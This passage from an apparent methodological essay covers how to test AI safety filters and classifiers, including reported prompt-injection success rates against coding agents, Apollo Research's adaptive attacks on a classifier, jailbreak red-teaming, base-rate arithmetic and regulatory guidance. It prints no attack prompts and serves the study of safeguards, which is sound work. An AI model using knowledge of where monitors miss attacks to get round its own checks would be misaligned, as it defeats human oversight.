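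The commissioned test also provides little evidence of how much the check helps. With the check off, the same attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time, so the check had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had been tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. They were more informative about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where they succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with its automatic review on.

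An exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, came closer to an adaptive test. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the fix extends beyond the attacks Apollo had shared. Anthropic doesn't describe a later round in which Apollo studied the stronger classifier and designed new attacks against it.

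### Why most alarms can be false

The mix of requests affects whether a test result carries over to real use, even when attackers don't adapt. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the requests it flags are harmful.

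In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests it flags, the share of alarms that are correct is

bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

| Share of requests that are harmful | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- |
| 50%, as in the shop's test set | 99.5% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 1.9% |

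The filter's flags are almost always correct on a balanced test set but nearly always wrong in use, where harmful requests are much rarer. Catching every harmful request would raise the share of correct flags in the bottom row to only 2.0%. Cutting false alarms tenfold, to 0.05% of harmless requests, would raise it to 16%.

The same logic applies to Claude Code's two-stage classifier. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous (a hypothetical rate), Anthropic's measured error rates imply that about 0.1% of alarms from the quick stage alone would be correct, and about 2% of alarms from both stages together.

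Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Anthropic says a false alarm in Claude Code leads to one retry, because the agent learns why the action was blocked and usually finds another way. If the shop closed a customer's account at every alarm, it would lose about 50 honest customers for each attacker.

### Evidence from live traffic

Real traffic has the right mix of requests by definition, so it is the best place to measure how many extra refusals a filter causes. For a later version of their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues measured a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. That is 19 extra refusals, so the confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, a difference that an average over all users hides.

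The same paper reports that attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier prototype of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused about 44% of live traffic. For the version with the low refusal rate, the evidence of security comes from automated tests, in which it blocked over 95% of held-out attacks. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points therefore come from different versions of the system.

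Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on live traffic and records what it would block without blocking anything. Over a month, the production version flagged 0.05% of queries. They contrast this with the 0.38% from 2025, but that figure counted conversations, which can contain many queries. In their own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of queries, and the two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, both below the production version's rate.

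A flag rate is useful even if nobody checks the flags, because a filter that flags 0.05% of all queries can't be wrongly flagging more than 0.05% of them. But the flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests the filter misses. In the example with 1 harmful request in 10,000, only about 1 unflagged request in 200,000 is harmful, so reviewers could read unflagged requests for months without finding one. A shadow deployment also can't show how attackers respond to being blocked.

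To measure a filter's benefit, developers have to compare real outcomes with and without it. In a staged rollout, they switch it on for some users before others. Anthropic first made the safety check the default on individual and team plans and left it optional for large companies. A staged rollout limits the damage if something goes wrong, but the groups differ in more than whether they have the filter, so a simple comparison between them is weak evidence.

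Comparisons between users who chose different settings have the same weakness. Anthropic examined sessions that its monitoring had flagged and found serious harm the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users had chosen their own mode, and the monitoring may flag different kinds of session in each. If a larger share of the flagged automatic sessions involved only trivial problems, that alone would make their rate of serious harm lower.

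Randomized switching removes these differences. The shop could randomly turn the output filter on or off for each customer account, and later compare confirmed fraud, leaked records and abandoned conversations. It should randomize accounts rather than messages, because an attacker who is blocked will try again. Some will open a second account and be assigned to the other group, which makes the difference between the groups harder to measure.

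Measuring a filter's effect on rare harms takes very large trials. If fraud succeeds in 1 session in 10,000 and the filter halves that rate, the shop needs about 470,000 sessions per group to detect the difference with 80% power. Detecting a rise in refusals from 3% to 4% takes only about 5,300 per group. For severe harms, such as help with weapons, switching off a working filter at random would be indefensible, so developers have to rely on shadow deployments and hired attackers.

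A controlled experiment outside live use can supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected only six that the check had allowed, so chance can't explain the difference. But the testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, and they might be more careful at work.

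### Where static test sets still help

A fixed set of attacks is still the easiest way to compare arms, because developers can pair the results and rerun the test at any time. The result applies to attackers who reuse known methods. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers, even though determined attackers get through.

Fixed sets also catch regressions, meaning changes that break something that used to work. If the shop edits the critic's prompt and several attacks that had always failed now succeed in repeated runs, the edit probably weakened the defense. If all the old attacks still fail, the developers still don't know whether new ones would.

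Static tests carry over to real use best when they measure over-refusal, because honest customers don't adapt their requests to trigger the filter. If the 200 harmless requests are a random sample of the shop's real traffic, the interval for over-refusal also applies to next month's customers, unless the traffic changes. These tests also take little compute to enlarge. Beyer and colleagues point out that checking for a needless refusal takes a single reply, while one widely used automated attack runs the model 256,000 times for each harmful prompt at its default settings.

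## How much evidence a claim that a safety component works should have

The shop's developers could mean at least five things when they say that the critic works. Each usually takes more evidence to support than the one before it.

| Claim | Minimum design | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test set: the critic lowers attack success on these 200 attacks | Both arms face the same attacks in several alternating runs, and people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts in each arm | The difference disappears in further runs or after correction for the judge's errors |
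| Generality: it also does so for new attacks, runs, prompts and models | Enough unused attacks to detect the smallest effect that matters, spread over several wordings and at least three main models | The interval rules out an effect that matters, or the effect reverses under a reasonable wording or model |
| Value: it beats an equally costly alternative | An extra arm spends the same amount on something else | The alternative stops at least as many attacks and refuses no more honest customers |
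| Resistance: it holds against people trying to defeat it | Skilled attackers who know how the critic works get the same time and money against each arm | An affordable attack succeeds about as often with the critic as without it |
| Benefit: it reduces harm in use at an acceptable cost in over-refusal | The shop switches the critic on for randomly chosen accounts, then compares confirmed harm and refusals | Harm falls by less than a minimum, or refusals rise by more than a maximum, that the shop fixed in advance |

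Testing can refute a claim that a critic resists attack regardless of the attackers' effort, but can never prove it. The developers can make the claim testable by limiting that effort, for example by claiming that ten experienced attackers who have read the critic's prompt won't find a reliable attack in 40 hours each.

A component can fail to meet one claim in the table and still meet a later one. A filter that experts easily bypass does not meet the resistance claim, but it may still prevent most of the harm if few of the shop's attackers are experts. A critic that performs worse than an equally expensive alternative may still reduce harm, but at a higher cost than necessary.

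Claims often go further than the tests behind them. "The critic makes the agent safer" is a claim about benefit, but the shop's ablation table covers only its 200 attacks, in one run under one prompt. Batalis makes a similar point about biology, that a model's ability to spot errors testers added to published lab protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone fix a failed experiment.

### The argument for a high standard

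The case for demanding strong evidence has four premises:

1. The claim that a safety component works is causal.
2. Other people rely on it.
3. The component's failures are hard to observe.
4. Developers gain from a favorable result.

All five claims in the table are causal. The claim that the critic works means that more attacks would succeed without it. A good score for the full pipeline is no evidence of that, so the developers need a control arm. This doesn't establish how certain they have to be.

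Developers rely on some safety components more than others. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, warn that safeguards may soon become "load bearing", meaning that a developer can release a model safely only because they are there. A tone check on an agent that is already safe is not load bearing. However, reliance can grow without anyone deciding that it should. If the shop adds a critic on weak evidence and a year later raises the agent's refund limit because it expects the critic to catch mistakes, a much riskier decision now rests on the same evidence.

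The failures of a filter meant to block dangerous information are hard to observe. An answer that helped a criminal looks like any other, and the harm may come months later or never be traced to the model. Refund fraud shows up in a shop's accounts, so if the shop can also reverse it, the shop can learn from use and needs less evidence before deployment.

Vendors gain from a favorable result. An in-house team that pays for every critic call has some reason to want to remove the critic, although the engineer who built it may not. Independent testing is a better remedy for these incentives than a larger test, because the developers would still choose the larger test's attacks, judge and cutoff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, recommends keeping the red team (the people who try to break the system) separate from those who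 build the safeguards, so that they don't share blind spots.

Every claim that a safety component works needs a test with a control arm, and a developer with a stake in the result also needs outside testers. Near-certainty is necessary only when people rely on the component and might not notice if it failed.

### Two decisions about one filter

A cheap, harmless filter can be worth adding on weak evidence, which is the main objection to demanding near-certainty for every component. A simple calculation shows when the objection holds. Let p be the probability that a filter works. Suppose the filter costs 1 whether or not it works, and saves 20 if it does. The expected gain from adding it is

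20p − 1

which is positive whenever p is above 5%.

Now suppose the developers would release a new agent only because the filter is there. They gain 5 if it works and lose 100 if it doesn't. The expected gain from releasing the agent is

5p − 100(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above 100/105, or about 95%. In general, if G is the net gain when the component works and L is the loss when it doesn't, the threshold is

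L / (L + G)

For the cheap filter, L is 1 and G is 19. These payoffs are invented, but a filter could easily pass one threshold and fail the other with the same test results.

To compare a test result with a threshold, the developers need to convert the result into a probability that the filter works. They can use the earlier formula for the share of favorable results that are true, with the share of similar filters that work as the starting probability. A significant benefit in a test with 80% power multiplies the odds that the filter works by 32 (80% divided by 2.5%).

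| Evidence | Probability that the filter works, if half of similar filters do | If one in ten does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 10% |
| No significant benefit in a test with 80% power | 17% | 2% |
| Significant benefit in a test with 35% power | 93% | 61% |
| Significant benefit in a test with 80% power | 97% | 78% |
| Significant benefit in two independent tests with 80% power | 99.9% | 99% |

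The cheap filter is worth adding in nine of the ten cases. If half of similar filters work, the cheap filter is still worth adding even after a good test finds no significant benefit. The release is justified in only three cases, and a single significant result from a small test is never enough to justify it.

Testing the cheap filter may cost more than the test is worth. With p at 50%, a perfect test is worth at most 0.5, because it could only save the shop from wasting 1 on a useless filter, which would happen half the time. For the release, a perfect test is still worth 3 when p is 97%, because there is still a 3% chance of losing 100.

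These probabilities assume that tests are unbiased and fully reported. If a biased judge or selective reporting raises a useless filter's chance of a favorable result from 2.5% to 10%, the 97% in the table falls to 89%, below the threshold for release. A second test with the same judge would not be independent, so it would add much less evidence than shown in the last row.

A claim that a safety component "works" should cover everything the decision depends on. Suppose the developers are 99% sure that a filter stops ordinary attacks, and 90% sure that if it does, it also stops determined attackers. If the release depends on both, the probability that the filter works is about 89%. Testing it on more ordinary attacks could raise that to at most 90%.

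The objection also depends on the filter being harmless, and few filters are. If ten filters each wrongly block a different 0.5% of honest requests, together they block 5%. The cost of 1 has to include those refusals, the added delay and the risk that the shop later relies on the filter for something more important.

### Statistical guidance from NIST

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap between claims about a test set and more general claims. This report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included.

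The same distinction applies to a component's effect. Suppose the shop runs its 200 attacks five times in each arm, finds an effect of 2 points, and has the mix of noise that Wang found on MATH500. For these 200 attacks, the standard error is about 0.8 points and the interval is 0.5 to 3.5. For attacks of this kind in general, the standard error is 1.1 points and the interval is −0.2 to 4.2. The critic's effect is therefore significant for these 200 attacks but not for attacks of this kind in general. NIST reports the same pattern for some pairs among 22 language models.

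Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model as one way to estimate generalized accuracy. For an ablation, a simple version would be

log-odds that an attack succeeds = overall level + component effect + difficulty of the attack

where the analyst treats each attack's difficulty as a random draw. When its assumptions hold, such a model often gives narrower intervals than simple averages. One assumption in this version is that the critic shifts the log-odds of every attack equally. A filter that stops one kind of attack completely and ignores the rest would violate it, so the analyst would need another term that lets the effect vary between attacks.

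NIST mainly asks evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) is a good example. It fits mixed models with a random term for each prompt, lists the primary tests that share a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and labels the remaining analyses exploratory.

NIST's guidance concerns how models perform on benchmarks, and other statistical guidance is similarly limited. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends power analysis and checking automated graders against human judgments, but it does not cover safeguard testing or the interpretation of results.

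### Guidance on safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and write a justification that outsiders can criticize. The evidence can come from attacks on the whole system or on single components, and AISI wants third parties to gather or review it. These five steps suit the resistance claim well, but AISI does not specify a sample size or level of confidence.

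The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to tying the evidence required for a safety component to how much a developer relies on it. Its chapter for the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to testing safety mitigations more broadly and deeply the more they rely on them to judge a risk acceptable. The tests must include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

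The code also defines rigor as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Companies may show internal validity through large enough samples, measures of significance and power, and repeated tests that vary the strength of prompts and mitigations. Varying the mitigations amounts to an ablation. Evaluators must also get adequate access to the model versions with the fewest mitigations, because they would otherwise have no control arm.

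The main weakness is that the code offers its statistical items only as examples of how a company might show rigor. It gives no figure for "large enough", so a company could run a weak test and still argue that it complied. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators, but they can proceed without them if an early search finds nobody qualified or if the model is similar to one already judged safe.

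### Safety cases

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the AI Security Institute, proposes using a safety case to determine what measured level of safeguard performance corresponds to an acceptable level of risk. In a safety case, developers argue step by step that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose are acceptably low, and give evidence for each step. Safety cases formally began in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

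Clymer and colleagues work through a hypothetical safety case for an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A red team tries to get the assistant to fulfill a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how much each member achieves in a given time. An "uplift model" combines these results with experts' estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed, and calculates the expected harm added by the assistant. The developer releases the assistant only if this estimate is below a threshold, then keeps testing and tightens the safeguards before the estimate reaches that threshold.

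The argument is a tree of smaller claims that a critic can dispute one by one. For example, the requests must be representative, the red team must be more competent than the average novice, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in deployment.

The developer in this example also tests some components separately. Constantly banning the red team's accounts would waste the team's time, so its members keep their accounts and take a time penalty for each ban they would have received. Another team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. Combining the two results is practical, but it could miss interactions between bans and the other safeguards, which only a test with all the safeguards switched on would reveal.

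Clymer and colleagues' uplift model depends partly on surveyed expert opinion, so even a precise red-team result can lead to a rough estimate of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise concludes that relating red-team results to overall risk needs more research.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on tests at the time of release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. Without that development history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

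An ablation may not always be the best evidence that a safety component works. If a shop uses ordinary code to reject every refund above $100, it can confirm that the limit works by inspecting the code and testing a few boundary cases, without running 1,200 attacks. Those checks can't give the same assurance about a critic built on a language model, so the shop has to rely much more on testing it.

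### How medicine grades evidence

Medical researchers often use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high, and reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons, which *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings* explains in its plan for a medical review. Each has a counterpart in ablations:

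| Reason to lower the rating | Example in an ablation |
| --- | --- |
| Risk of bias | The judge misses more harmful replies in one arm |
| Imprecision | The shop tests 200 attacks once each |
| Inconsistency | The effect changes with the prompt or the model |
| Indirectness | Old attacks stand in for attackers who adapt |
| Publication bias | Developers try 20 wordings and report one |

The evidence for the shop's critic would be rated high at first because it comes from a controlled experiment. It would then lose at least one level for imprecision and another for indirectness, leaving it at low or very low for any claim about real attackers.

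GRADE also separates the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) describe a version in which doctors generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. When certainty is low, they make a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances. They weigh patients' values separately, starting with the smallest difference that patients would consider important. For the shop, a conditional recommendation might be to run the critic but not to raise the refund limit because of it.

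The analogy with medicine has limits. Attackers can study a safety component and look for ways around it. Most diseases don't adapt to a treatment this way, though bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics. A drug stays the same molecule for decades, while a developer may replace the model behind a critic within months, so evidence about a pipeline goes out of date much faster. GRADE rates a body of evidence that often comes from several research teams, but a new safety filter may have only one study, by the company that built it. Developers do have one advantage over doctors, because they can give the same attack to both arms as many times as they like, while a doctor can't treat a patient and also observe what would have happened without treatment.

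### Small sets for development, full sets for headline claims

Beyer and colleagues propose using a small fixed subset in development and the full dataset for headline claims, which fits the two thresholds. A developer who wrongly drops one of eight ideas loses little, while a company that wrongly announces that a filter is secure may lose a great deal. They want each benchmark's documentation to state which claims each tier can and can't support, and they assign ablations to the small tier. That is reasonable while developers are still choosing components, but an ablation that a company cites as the reason to trust a filter is a headline claim and needs the full dataset.

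Beyer and colleagues also explain why researchers keep using small tests. Strong attacks on language models need so much computing power that larger datasets would exclude many academic groups. Small datasets let researchers try more ideas and are enough to reveal large effects. For example, one team used 50 prompts to show convincingly that its attacks succeed very often.

A sample of 50 attacks is better suited to showing that a defense is broken than to showing that it works. If all 50 succeed, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate is 93% to 100%, enough to call the defense broken. If none succeed, the interval is 0% to 7%. This interval is just as wide, but a 7% success rate could be disastrous for a filter that a release depends on.

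Another defense of current practice is that machine learning has advanced quickly despite flawed measurements. Beyer and colleagues mention image generation, where the images kept improving while researchers criticized the standard metrics. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied how benchmarks went wrong and still drove progress. This is a good reason to tolerate noisy tests in exploratory research, because other teams will eventually abandon methods that don't work. The argument is weak before a release, when customers would be the ones to discover the mistake.

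Beyer and colleagues say that academics get too little credit for maintaining shared evaluation software, so many teams write their own. Testing on a custom subset saves one team money but forces later researchers to rerun every baseline. Beyer and colleagues propose mandatory guidelines for each subfield and want reviewers to reject papers that ignore them. The evidence that checklists change what researchers do is weak, so rejecting papers would probably have more effect than adding another checklist.

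### What an ablation report should state

- Which of the five claims the ablation supports, and what decision depends on it.
- What the developers removed or replaced, whether they retuned the rest, and the model versions, prompts and settings in each arm.
- Where the items came from, how many independent sources they represent, and how many times each one ran.
- Counts of successful attacks and refused harmless requests for every arm, including the bare pipeline, with the result for each item in a public file.
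- The paired effect with its interval, the kinds of variation that the interval covers, and the minimum detectable effect.
- The judge, its instructions, and its error rates in each arm according to human labels.
- Every comparison and variant that the developers tried, and which ones they planned in advance.
- What the component costs, and how an equally costly alternative performed.
- Who attacked the system, what they knew, how long they had, and who paid them.
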